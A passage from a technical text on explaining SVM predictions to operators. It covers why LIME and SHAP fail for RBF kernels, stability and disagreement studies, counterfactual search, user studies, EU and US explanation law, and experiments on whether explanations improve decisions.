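An RBF SVM's output is close to its constant b for any case far from every support vector, and altered cases can easily be that far away when there are many features. For two independent points from a standard normal distribution, each feature adds 2 to the expected squared distance, so with 20 features it is about 40. At γ = 0.5, the kernel value at that distance is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Even with 500 support vectors, the nearest would typically have a kernel value below 0.001.

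Real cases can be much closer together because their measurements are correlated. Suppose every pair of the 20 sensors has a correlation of 0.9. Two cases from machines running at the same overall level are then about 4 apart in squared distance, and their similarity is 0.14. LIME draws each feature separately, so its samples are about 22 away even from a support vector at the average level, with a similarity of about 0.00002. The SVM can therefore work well on real cases while its output for LIME's samples stays close to the constant term b.

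LIME's coefficients then shrink towards zero, and their order depends on random differences. The average error of its formula may still look excellent, because a constant output of b fits nearly every sample.

KernelSHAP fails in a less obvious way. It keeps some of the case's values and replaces the rest. Replacing one feature leaves the altered case nearby, but replacing ten of the 20 typically puts it about 20 away. In the extreme, the SVM returns b unless all 20 features keep their original values. Each feature then changes the output only when it is added last, so Shapley's rule gives each exactly one twentieth of f − b. The operator therefore sees 20 equal bars in every rerun.

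For the seventh test, the engineer takes each altered case z and computes the largest value of K(xᵢ, z) over all support vectors xᵢ, then does the same for held-out real cases. If this value reaches 0.1 for nearly all the real cases but few of the altered ones, the explanation mostly describes regions where the SVM has no data. LIME's samples should be counted in proportion to their weights, because distant samples have little effect on its explanation.

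The result depends heavily on γ. For 20 standardised features, scikit-learn's default γ is 0.05, which gives two independent points a typical similarity of 0.14. An engineer who has tuned γ upwards has more reason to worry. Irrelevant sensors make the problem worse because the RBF kernel includes every sensor when it calculates distance. Adding 28 of them to the two-sensor machine raises the typical squared distance from 4 to 60.

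If the test fails, the engineer can sample closer to the case, use one similar real case as SHAP's background, or retrain the SVM without the sensors it doesn't need. The kernel-specific methods avoid the problem by working directly from the support vectors.

### When methods disagree

An engineer who runs several methods on the same prediction will often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one said that the sizes of the numbers were not comparable between methods.

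Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If LIME lists pressure, temperature and vibration, and SHAP lists temperature, pressure and vibration, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is one third.

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. Its models for tabular data were logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, and did not include an SVM. For a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on the criminal records, which have seven.

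In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method was better in theory or newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve the conflict. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86% without a principled method. The other two proposed measuring a property such as fidelity.

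Choosing by intuition is particularly risky. It would have led Ribeiro and colleagues to reject the explanation that exposed the bad model, because it listed "Posting" as a reason for predicting atheism.

Many disagreements between explanations come from the methods rather than the SVM. When the two-sensor machine's pressure is 3 and its temperature is 1/3, SHAP still gives each reading 0.5. LIME, with samples around the case, gives the pressure 0.33 and the temperature 3, because a change in temperature has nine times the effect of the same change in pressure. Both explanations are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement only if the methods share their assumptions, such as the value function and the reference cases. Different assumptions probably explain the correlation of 0.12 in the chemistry study.

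An engineer should first make both methods explain the decision value with matching reference cases, and then rerun them to rule out noise. If the methods still disagree, the engineer can settle what matters to the operator with a few direct queries to the model. Here, lowering the temperature by a third of a standard deviation brings the decision value to 0, while lowering the pressure by the same amount leaves it at 0.89.

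### Stability measured in 2026

Several studies from 2026 measured the stability of both methods on tabular data. Only Conti and colleagues included an SVM.

| Study | Models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti and colleagues | SVM, random forest, logistic regression, decision tree | Random seed, 50 runs | SHAP more stable |
| Patel | Random forest | Random seed, 3 to 5 runs | LIME about five times as noisy as KernelSHAP |
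| *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* | Neural network, XGBoost | Repeated runs | SHAP more consistent across models |
| *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* | Random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost | 3% noise in the case | SHAP more stable in all 12 comparisons |
| Pereira and colleagues | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | Small changes to the case | LIME more stable but less faithful |

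For the SVM, Conti and colleagues counted how many top features each method could rank reliably. SHAP did at least as well as LIME in every case on the diabetes and customer data, in 97% of cases on the mobile phone data and in 80% on the heart disease data. On the first two datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical across runs.

That doesn't answer the question for an SVM with 30 sensors, where KernelSHAP has to sample and the engineer has to measure the resulting noise. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* used an exact SHAP method for tree models, which doesn't work on SVMs. Velmurugan and colleagues, who found SHAP perfectly stable on XGBoost, probably did the same.

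Pereira and colleagues found the opposite, which shows how much the settings matter. They gave KernelSHAP only 200 samples on datasets that averaged 93 features, where the software's default would be over 2,200, so much of its instability may have been sampling noise. They gave LIME a kernel width of only 0.1 and suggest that such narrow neighbourhoods may capture too little of the model's behaviour. An explanation that hardly responds to the model can easily be stable, and on cases that all the models classified correctly, LIME's average faithfulness was between −0.08 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP.

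*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both LIME and SHAP unstable on a neural network, with average scores below its threshold of 0.50, and left both out of its combined explanations. So even though SHAP does better than LIME, it may not be stable enough for a particular SVM.

### Which method for which question

These studies compare LIME with SHAP, and the chemistry studies compare KernelSHAP with kernel-specific values. None compares extracted rules with attributions on the same SVM, so the last column of the table is based on separate evidence.

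| | LIME | KernelSHAP | Kernel-specific attributions | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How does the output vary around this case? | Why does this case differ from the background cases? | Which features make this case resemble the support vectors of one class? | When does the SVM choose this class? |
| Scope | One decision | One decision | One decision | All decisions, or one with an anchor |
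| Stability | Varies with seed and width | No sampling noise up to 11 features by default | Same in every run | Fixed until someone extracts new rules |
| Fidelity | R² often near 0.5 | Total always correct, shares subject to sampling error | Shapley versions exact for their own definition of absence | 79% to 100% agreement on small datasets |
| Cost with 30 features | 5,000 SVM evaluations | About 210,000 with 100 background cases | Usually milliseconds | One extraction, then almost nothing |
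| Typical failure | Reversed sign, or an unused sensor on the list | Impossible filled-in cases, or the wrong comparison | No stated reference case | Gaps, exceptions, or a redundant sensor |

A machine operator who asks why the alarm sounded now rather than earlier needs a SHAP explanation that uses the last normal reading as background. If the SVM has an RBF kernel, the engineer can compute the SHAP values exactly. The engineer still needs to check for distant cases, because the exact calculation mixes the two readings in the same way as KernelSHAP.

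If the operator wants to know what would stop the alarm, the engineer should test the SVM directly by varying one or two readings within their realistic range. LRP scores can suggest which readings to try first.

Rules are the right explanation for someone who wants to know in general when the SVM raises an alarm, provided their fidelity is high for both alarms and non-alarms. A loan officer can also quote a rule as the reason for a refusal, but only after checking that the SVM's decision changes when the applicant no longer meets the rule's conditions.

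For a fraud analyst with a customer waiting, rules and kernel-specific attributions are fast enough.

LIME is most useful to the engineer before the SVM goes into service, especially for text. Its explanations can change with the random seed and neighbourhood width, which is a serious drawback for an operator's daily use on tabular data. SHAP values have a clearer meaning for that purpose.

If no method passes the tests, the engineer should train a linear SVM on the same data and compare its errors in each class with those of the original. If the errors are similar, the linear SVM can replace the original, and its weights can be used directly as the reasons for a decision. If the original is clearly better, the operator should get its decision without a list of reasons, along with a warning when the case is unlike any support vector.

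## Presenting an explanation to someone without technical training

An explanation can be stable and faithful to the SVM and still fail because the operator doesn't understand it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. The format partly determines which wrong conclusion the operator draws. To compare formats, we can express the two-sensor machine's readings in real units. Suppose the usual pressure is 6 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, and the usual temperature is 70 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. In these units, the alarm at (1, 1) sounded at 6.5 bar and 75 degrees.

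### One alarm in four formats

| Format | What the operator sees | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart | Two equally long bars pointing towards "alarm", labelled "pressure +0.5" and "temperature +0.5" | Each reading caused half of the fault |
| Rule | "Pressure is above 6 bar and temperature is above 70 degrees, so the alarm sounds." | Anything below 6 bar and 70 degrees is safe |
| Counterfactual | "The alarm would clear if the pressure were just below 6 bar, or if the temperature were just below 70 degrees." | Turn the pressure down |
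| Text | "The alarm sounded because pressure and temperature are both above usual. A high reading on only one of them would not have set it off." | The high readings are what is wrong with the machine |

The bar chart shows the operator that both readings contribute equally to the alarm. Unlike the other three formats, it does not show how the two readings work together. An operator who took the 0.5 as an instruction might lower the pressure by half a standard deviation, to 6.25 bar, and the alarm would keep sounding.

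An advantage of the rule is that the operator can check it against the gauges. But the rule doesn't show how close the machine is to the boundary, and it covers only one of the two kinds of alarm. The alarm also sounds when both readings are lower than usual, so someone who remembers 6 bar and 70 degrees as upper limits won't understand an alarm at 5.5 bar and 65 degrees.

The counterfactual is the most practical of the four explanations and probably the most dangerous. Its "or" means one or the other but not both, because lowering both readings, say to 5.9 bar and 69 degrees, sets the alarm off again. Users could also mistake it for advice. If a failing pump is raising both the pressure and the temperature, opening a relief valve might silence the alarm while the pump goes on failing. The SVM's training data link pairs of readings to faults but don't include what caused the readings.

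The two sentences of text are the easiest to understand, and a colleague can read them out over the phone. But most people will probably think "because" introduces the cause of the fault, when it introduces the reason for the SVM's decision. The wording "The model raised the alarm because" is a little clumsier but safer.

### Finding a counterfactual for a kernel SVM

With two sensors and a short formula, anyone can see what would clear the alarm. In general, software has to search for the smallest change that gives the other class. Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2020), in *A Weighted Solution to SVM Actionability and Interpretability*, describe such a search for linear, polynomial and RBF kernels. They want the changed case to be clearly in the other class, so they place it on the far edge of the margin. For a case x that starts as an alarm, the search minimises

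Σ wᵢ² (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² subject to f(x′) = −1

where x′ is the changed case. The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for features that are harder to change. With a kernel, the search takes three steps:

1. Start from the nearest support vector on the far edge of the margin.
2. Take a small step that shortens the weighted distance to the original case, leaving out any part of the step that would change f.
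3. Repeat until the distance stops falling.

If the edge is curved, each step drifts slightly away from it, so the engineer should check the decision value at the end.

For the alarm at (1, 1), with equal weights, the search can start from the support vector at (1, −1), which is 2 away, and it ends at about (1.62, −0.62), which is 1.73 away. In the machine's units, the recommendation is to lower the temperature from 75 to 67 degrees and raise the pressure from 6.5 to 6.8 bar. This is mathematically correct, because at a higher pressure the temperature doesn't have to fall as far for the product to reach −1. But no operator should raise the pressure on a machine that is sounding an alarm. If the class only has to change, and the product doesn't have to reach −1, the shortest route is to bring one reading down to just below usual and leave the other alone, which is also much easier to explain.

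Aiming for the far edge, where the decision value is −1, does protect against another kind of bad advice. In the one-sensor RBF example with an offset of −0.1, the alarm wrongly stops at readings above about 2.5. From a reading of 2, the smallest change that stops the alarm would therefore be to raise the reading. But the decision value above 2.5 never falls below −0.1, so a search that requires −1 excludes that region and ends at a reading of about −0.8.

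Sometimes no such point exists. In the RBF version of the two-sensor machine, suppose the temperature is 3 standard deviations above usual and can't come down quickly. The decision value then stays above about −0.16 at every pressure, so a search for a point at −1 finds nothing, even though any pressure below usual would clear the alarm. The engineer could accept a smaller margin here, as long as the operator knows that the result is borderline.

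Other counterfactuals call for changes that nobody can make. A loan applicant can't become younger, so the software should hold age at its current value and search over the other features. In a linear SVM, this adds the contribution of age to the offset b. Linked features are harder to handle. If the temperature follows the pressure, an operator who lowers the pressure to just below its usual value may soon have both readings below usual and get another alarm.

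Denton and Salleb-Aouissi tested their method on data from a study of 1,419 middle-aged men, using SVMs that predicted the risk of atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries. With an RBF kernel, the average weighted distance to a risk-free prediction was 0.011, compared with 0.073 for moving to the nearest support vector. An improvement is expected, because the search starts from the nearest support vector and then looks for something closer.

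The weights are a bigger worry. Tobacco and alcohol got the lowest weight, 0.05, which makes giving up smoking one of the easiest changes in the model, although the paper mentions it as an example of a hard one. Body weight and body mass index were separate features, so the method could recommend changing one without the other, which an adult of fixed height can't do. Denton and Salleb-Aouissi measured distances and predicted risk, not whether patients could follow the recommendations. Someone who knows the patients, or the machine, should set the weights.

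### Whether people can predict the model

Researchers often test comprehension by asking people to predict a model's output from an explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this task to test how much an explanation's accuracy matters to its reader. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves in which a coloured band marked the stretch a simulated AI had supposedly used. The AI chose class A if that stretch contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people had to rely on the band.

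Each participant belonged to one of four groups. In the first, the band covered exactly the right stretch. In the other three, it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who could state the rule |
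|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so explanations that were 70% correct were nearly worthless. It is unclear whether 85% is good enough. The difference between explanations that are 85% correct and those that are 100% correct could plausibly be from zero to about 15 percentage points.

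The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others did no better than guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the pattern the AI used. Some of the other 11 may have learned it without being able to describe it.

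People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group given fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group whose explanations were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although they were practically guessing. An engineer will therefore learn little by asking operators whether an explanation is clear. It is better to show them a new pair of readings and ask whether the alarm will sound.

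Baer and colleagues measured the position of a coloured band, which isn't comparable with the fidelity of a rule set, so the 70% in their experiment is not a threshold for an SVM's rules or SHAP values. As in the experiment, though, a correct explanation of an SVM's decision can probably fail to help half of its readers, especially if it marks which part of the input the model used but not what the model detected there.

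### How people read attributions

An operator using a SHAP chart is working with a table of readings, not a curve. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied how people reason in that situation. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output for cases with five features, such as wines described by their acidity and alcohol content. They then ran an online experiment with 335 people. The models were neural networks and boosted trees, explained with LIME or SHAP.

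Some participants saw signed bars for and against a class, others saw importance scores with every negative value set to zero, and a third group saw no explanation. All the students who saw signed bars ended up adding them. They often looked only at the longest bars or counted how many pointed each way. Counting fails when one long bar outweighs several short ones.

Students had more trouble with importance scores. Some used earlier cases to work out a direction for each score, then added up the results. Others recalled past cases with similar values for the features that scored highest. A few ignored the readings and looked for patterns in the scores, for example choosing one wine type whenever vinegar taint scored higher than alcohol. In the online experiment, Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of these strategies to people's answers. They estimated that people used this last strategy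 in only 3% to 7% of sessions with importance scores, but ignored the scores entirely in 22% to 35%.

People shown signed bars predicted the AI's output significantly better than people shown no explanation, and slightly better than people shown importance scores, though the details varied between datasets. This is limited evidence that SHAP charts help people understand a model, because anyone who can add up the bars can often predict the class. For the alarm at (1, 1), an operator can add 0.5 and 0.5 to get 1 and give the right answer without learning that both readings have to be high.

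The trials in which Rawshan and colleagues hid the explanations are better evidence of understanding. People who had practised with either kind of explanation still did better than those who had never seen one, so they had learned something about the AI. But the experiment excluded 165 people, a third of everyone recruited, because they failed a comprehension check on the display. A factory can't exclude operators who would fail such a check, so it would need to train them first, and the bars should at least have signs.

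A smaller study suggests that SHAP is harder to use than other explanations. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people, half of them new to machine learning, a program that produces explanations at the click of a button. Everyone could produce and interpret a ranking of features by overall importance, but only 80% could do the same with a KernelSHAP explanation of one case. The novices also tended to rate the explanations more highly than the experts, who complained of missing detail. The difference in ratings could be due to chance, but it fits what Baer and colleagues found about self-ratings, and the novices may have been satisfied because they didn't notice what was missing.

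### Rules and counterfactuals compared with charts

Researchers have tested rules on users much less often than the bar charts used with LIME and SHAP, although rules look easier to understand. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user studies of explanations. SHAP appeared in 33, LIME in 30 and decision trees in only six.

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed the same people several explanation formats in *The explanation dialogues*. Nine legal experts judged explanations of a random forest's decision to refuse a loan application, and six of them gave follow-up interviews. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual decision: SHAP charts, a table of counterfactual applicants, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome.

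The experts found most of this hard to understand. One said that it was unclear "even [to] me, who has read a paper or two". They liked the overall SHAP chart least, since it contained nothing about the applicant, and one suspected that it was misleading. Some found the SHAP charts for the individual decision useful, while others found them confusing.

The counterfactuals showed applicants which details to check for mistakes and what to improve before applying again. But some experts found the idea difficult and wanted to know how the software had chosen these examples. Opinions on the rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". The experts wanted to know what would happen to the thresholds in a rule if the applicant's other circumstances changed. This was a good question because a rule that holds for one applicant may not hold for another.

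Only four of the experts saw the rules and six saw the counterfactuals, so the study can't show which format is best. Although the experts work with AI and law professionally, several asked for plain written text instead of, or alongside, the charts. A loan officer's customers would find the charts even harder to understand.

Text also reaches people who can't use a chart. Only one of the 79 studies in the review by Peixoto and colleagues included participants who reported a visual impairment. Bar charts don't translate well into speech or touch, and charts that rely on red and blue don't work for some people with colour blindness. In preliminary work with blind and partially sighted people, simplified explanations were easier to understand than detailed ones.

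### Text written by a language model

An engineer can ask a language model to describe SHAP values. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built software that does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and tried it on a tree-based model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated three versions of the explanation from 1 to 5.

| Version | Lay people | Doctors |
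|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart and text from a one-line prompt | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart and text from a prompt that described the features and the purpose | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The lay people gained the most, and some said that reading the text in their own language helped, but their final score was barely above the middle of the scale. The study had seven participants and did not test whether anyone understood the explanation correctly, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond preference.

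The text also contained errors that were not in the chart. GPT sometimes confused the average prediction over all patients with the prediction for the patient in question, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of both to the prompt.

Their printed example has other problems. The text says one patient's high level of a liver enzyme is "possibly" due to alcohol use, but the data contain only blood tests, age and sex. GPT must have added the alcohol from general medical knowledge. The guess may be reasonable, but a patient would think the prediction model had detected drinking. For another enzyme, the SHAP value was slightly negative and the text suggests that the patient's level "might be in a safer range", but a SHAP value can't show whether a level is safe.

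Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, studied a case closer to the two-sensor machine. Their software recommends pressure and speed settings for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls, and GPT-5 writes an explanation from the SHAP values. Two process engineers and a specialist in these machines gave informal feedback. They skipped the breakdown and looked for the recommendation, so the researchers moved it to the first sentence. The experts also found the raw SHAP values unhelpful, and preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar" and a percentage of maximum speed to the raw speed.

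In the revised example, the software recommends lowering the pressure by 3 bar. According to the text, a coarser target for the product accounts for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, and coarser ore adds back about 0.5. The SHAP values are in bar because the output is a pressure. An SVM's decision value has no physical unit, so text explaining an SVM's decision should instead give the reading and its usual value.

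An SVM alarm also differs from a recommendation because it contains no advice. An engineer who follows Darm and colleagues in putting the most important thing first should start with the alarm and the factory's normal procedure for it. A language model prompted for a recommendation would have to make one up from the attributions.

For many SVMs a language model isn't necessary. Ordinary software can fill in a fixed sentence, such as "Pressure is 6.5 bar (usually 6) and temperature is 75 degrees (usually 70)", and it can't add a cause that isn't in its input. If the engineer does use a language model, a simple program can check that every number and sensor name in the text also occurs in the input. This check wouldn't have caught the remark about alcohol, so someone who knows the subject still has to read a sample of the texts.

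### What the law requires

The laws on automated decisions protect the people a decision affects, such as a refused loan applicant. A loan officer may therefore have to pass on an explanation that satisfies these laws. The laws don't give a machine operator a right to have an alarm explained.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and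 how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, so a list of support vectors and weights would surely fail. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A lender can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee make the final decision. The court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* by the law firm Arthur Cox.

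A SHAP chart covers part of what the court requires by showing the customer which data counted and in which direction, but it probably isn't enough alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which a counterfactual shows more directly than an attribution. In the loan study, a small majority of the legal experts considered counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision, while they were evenly split on the SHAP charts. They did not consider either adequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. A short text that lists the data used, names the main reasons and adds a realistic counterfactual seems the safest choice, though the court has not approved any specific method.

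Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

The start date of Article 86 is unclear. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. But the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk, so a refused applicant may not be able to rely on Article 86 until December 2027. The GDPR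 applies in the meantime.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons, and "your score was too low" doesn't count as one. Attributions fit this rule better than they fit the European one. The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to find the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. SHAP makes a similar comparison if the engineer uses the same group as background data. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how long would have been enough, so the notice doesn't need a counterfactual. But the reasons must be factors that the system scored. This is another argument for interventional SHAP values over conditional ones, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

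## Testing whether explanations help operators decide

An operator needs an explanation only if it leads to better or faster decisions, whereas the law may entitle a refused applicant to one regardless. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps operators by giving people cases with known outcomes and comparing their decisions with and without it. The results depend heavily on who takes part and what the comparison group sees.

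### What a fair test needs

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, call for testing explanations on the real task, with real data, people who do the task for a living, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation. Comprehension experiments, in which people predict the model's output, can't replace such a test, because the software already shows operators the output.

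The comparison group should see the same class and score as everyone else, but no explanation. In a study by Lundberg and others, five anaesthetists used data recorded during operations to judge whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, nobody saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction may account for the whole improvement.

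Another group should see a placebo that looks like an explanation but is unrelated to the decision, such as bars for randomly chosen features. People may slow down, or trust the model more, just because there is something to read. If the placebo works as well as the real explanation, its content made no difference.

The test also has to report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose an SVM is right in 90% of cases. Operators who see only its score follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and overrule it in 50% of those where it is wrong, so 77% of their decisions are correct. A persuasive explanation might raise the 80% to 85% but lower the 50% to 40%. Then 80.5% of their decisions would be correct, although they would catch fewer of the SVM's errors. In every 100 cases, they would wrongly overrule it in 4.5 fewer cases and wrongly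 follow it in one more. The explanation would do more harm than good if wrongly following the SVM were more than 4.5 times as harmful as wrongly overruling it.

### Experiments with SVMs

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on people with the two newsgroup SVMs, both of which had RBF kernels. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw both SVMs' explanations side by side for up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and then chose the SVM they thought would work better in the real world.

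Most people chose correctly, and LIME worked better than a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes. Showing a varied selection of posts instead of random ones also helped a lot. In a second experiment, people crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and SVMs retrained without those words did better on new web pages. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes.

These are good results for someone who has to choose or repair an SVM, but an operator can do neither and has to decide one case at a time.

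Lai and Tan (2018) tested that kind of decision in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* by asking people on Mechanical Turk whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The model, a linear SVM that used the words of each review, classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. The explanations came from the SVM's own weights, without LIME or SHAP. The ten words with the largest weights were shaded, with darker shades for larger weights. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

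| What people saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The SVM's class | 61.9% |
| The class and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The class and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The class and a statement that the SVM is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Shading words without showing the SVM's predicted class improved decisions only slightly. Shading words and showing the class seems to have helped a lot, but Lai and Tan also tested randomly shaded words as a placebo. People followed the SVM 78.7% of the time with the real shading and 73.4% with the random shading, both significantly more often than with the class alone.

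In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the experiment and estimated how much each addition raised accuracy over showing the class alone. The real shading added 10 percentage points and the random shading added 7, or about 70% of the same gain. They attribute the shading to LIME in their main text, but in their appendix they agree with the original paper that it came from the SVM's weights.

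The published figures also allow a rough estimate of overreliance. If people made 72.5% of decisions correctly while following an 87% accurate SVM 78.7% of the time, they must have followed it about 79% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong. The shading therefore did little to help them spot the SVM's mistakes. Their accuracy rose mainly because they followed a good model more often, and anyone who always followed it would have scored 87%. If the model had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have led to 53% correct decisions.

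Participants who were falsely told that the SVM was only about 50% accurate still followed it more than people who were given no accuracy figure. This effect disappeared when participants were also told that the SVM was "correct 5 out of 10 times". An engineer who tells operators an SVM's error rate should therefore express it as a count.

One participant had searched the reviews for "my" and "I" because a training example highlighted them. Lai and Tan suspected that people needed more teaching before they could use the shaded words. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) followed up with tutorials for the same task, using a linear SVM and a neural language model.

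Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why explanations often add little. An explanation is computed from the case and the model's output, so a perfect reasoner who has both learns nothing new from it. It can help only because real people miss some of the information in the case. They missed much of it in the hotel reviews, where their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. In another experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, most of the explanations contained almost no information that people hadn't already used. Their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

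### SHAP and LIME on tabular data

None of the remaining experiments used an SVM. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people tell true alarms from false ones. The participants were mainly students, although the task resembles a fraud analyst's.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest was right to flag people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged each case first with the model's confidence score, then again with a SHAP explanation added. They were right 59% of the time before the explanation and 61% after it. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. But the students had already given an answer and may have been reluctant to change it.

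A second experiment avoided this problem by showing each of 57 people some cases with SHAP and different cases without it. It again found no significant effect on accuracy, but SHAP did change people's reasoning. When they judged whether one pupil would pass mathematics, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it.

Two experiments used the same three professional fraud analysts and the same online retailer but reached different conclusions. The retailer's model, a variant of random forest, automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, so the analysts see mostly the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts review payments first with the data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. Half the payments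 were fraudulent.

With the data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time. With the score, their accuracy fell to 51%, perhaps because all these payments had scores near the threshold, where the score is not very informative. Accuracy rose to 60% with SHAP, 59% with LIME and 57% with TreeInterpreter, a method for decision trees. The explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but their advantage over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts considered LIME less helpful for working quickly than the other two methods. Its explanations were repetitive, with the same feature appearing in 90% of them.

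Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and the analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers used two placebo explanations, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

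They also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount, and blocking a genuine one costs 0.8 times its amount, partly because the customer may not come back.

| Analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Correct decisions | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
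| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score saved the analysts about 28 seconds per payment, but adding SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds. None of the explanations significantly improved any measure of the decisions, and placebo explanations did about as well as real ones. With LIME, the analysts made the most correct decisions but also lost the most revenue. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, yet would lose about 13% of the possible revenue if fraudulent and genuine payments were of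 similar size.

The researchers counted each referral to a senior colleague as 600 seconds when calculating these times. Without this penalty, the analysts took about 38 seconds per payment with the score alone. They took between 42 and 53 seconds with any of the explanations, including the placebos, since an extra box takes time to read whatever it contains.

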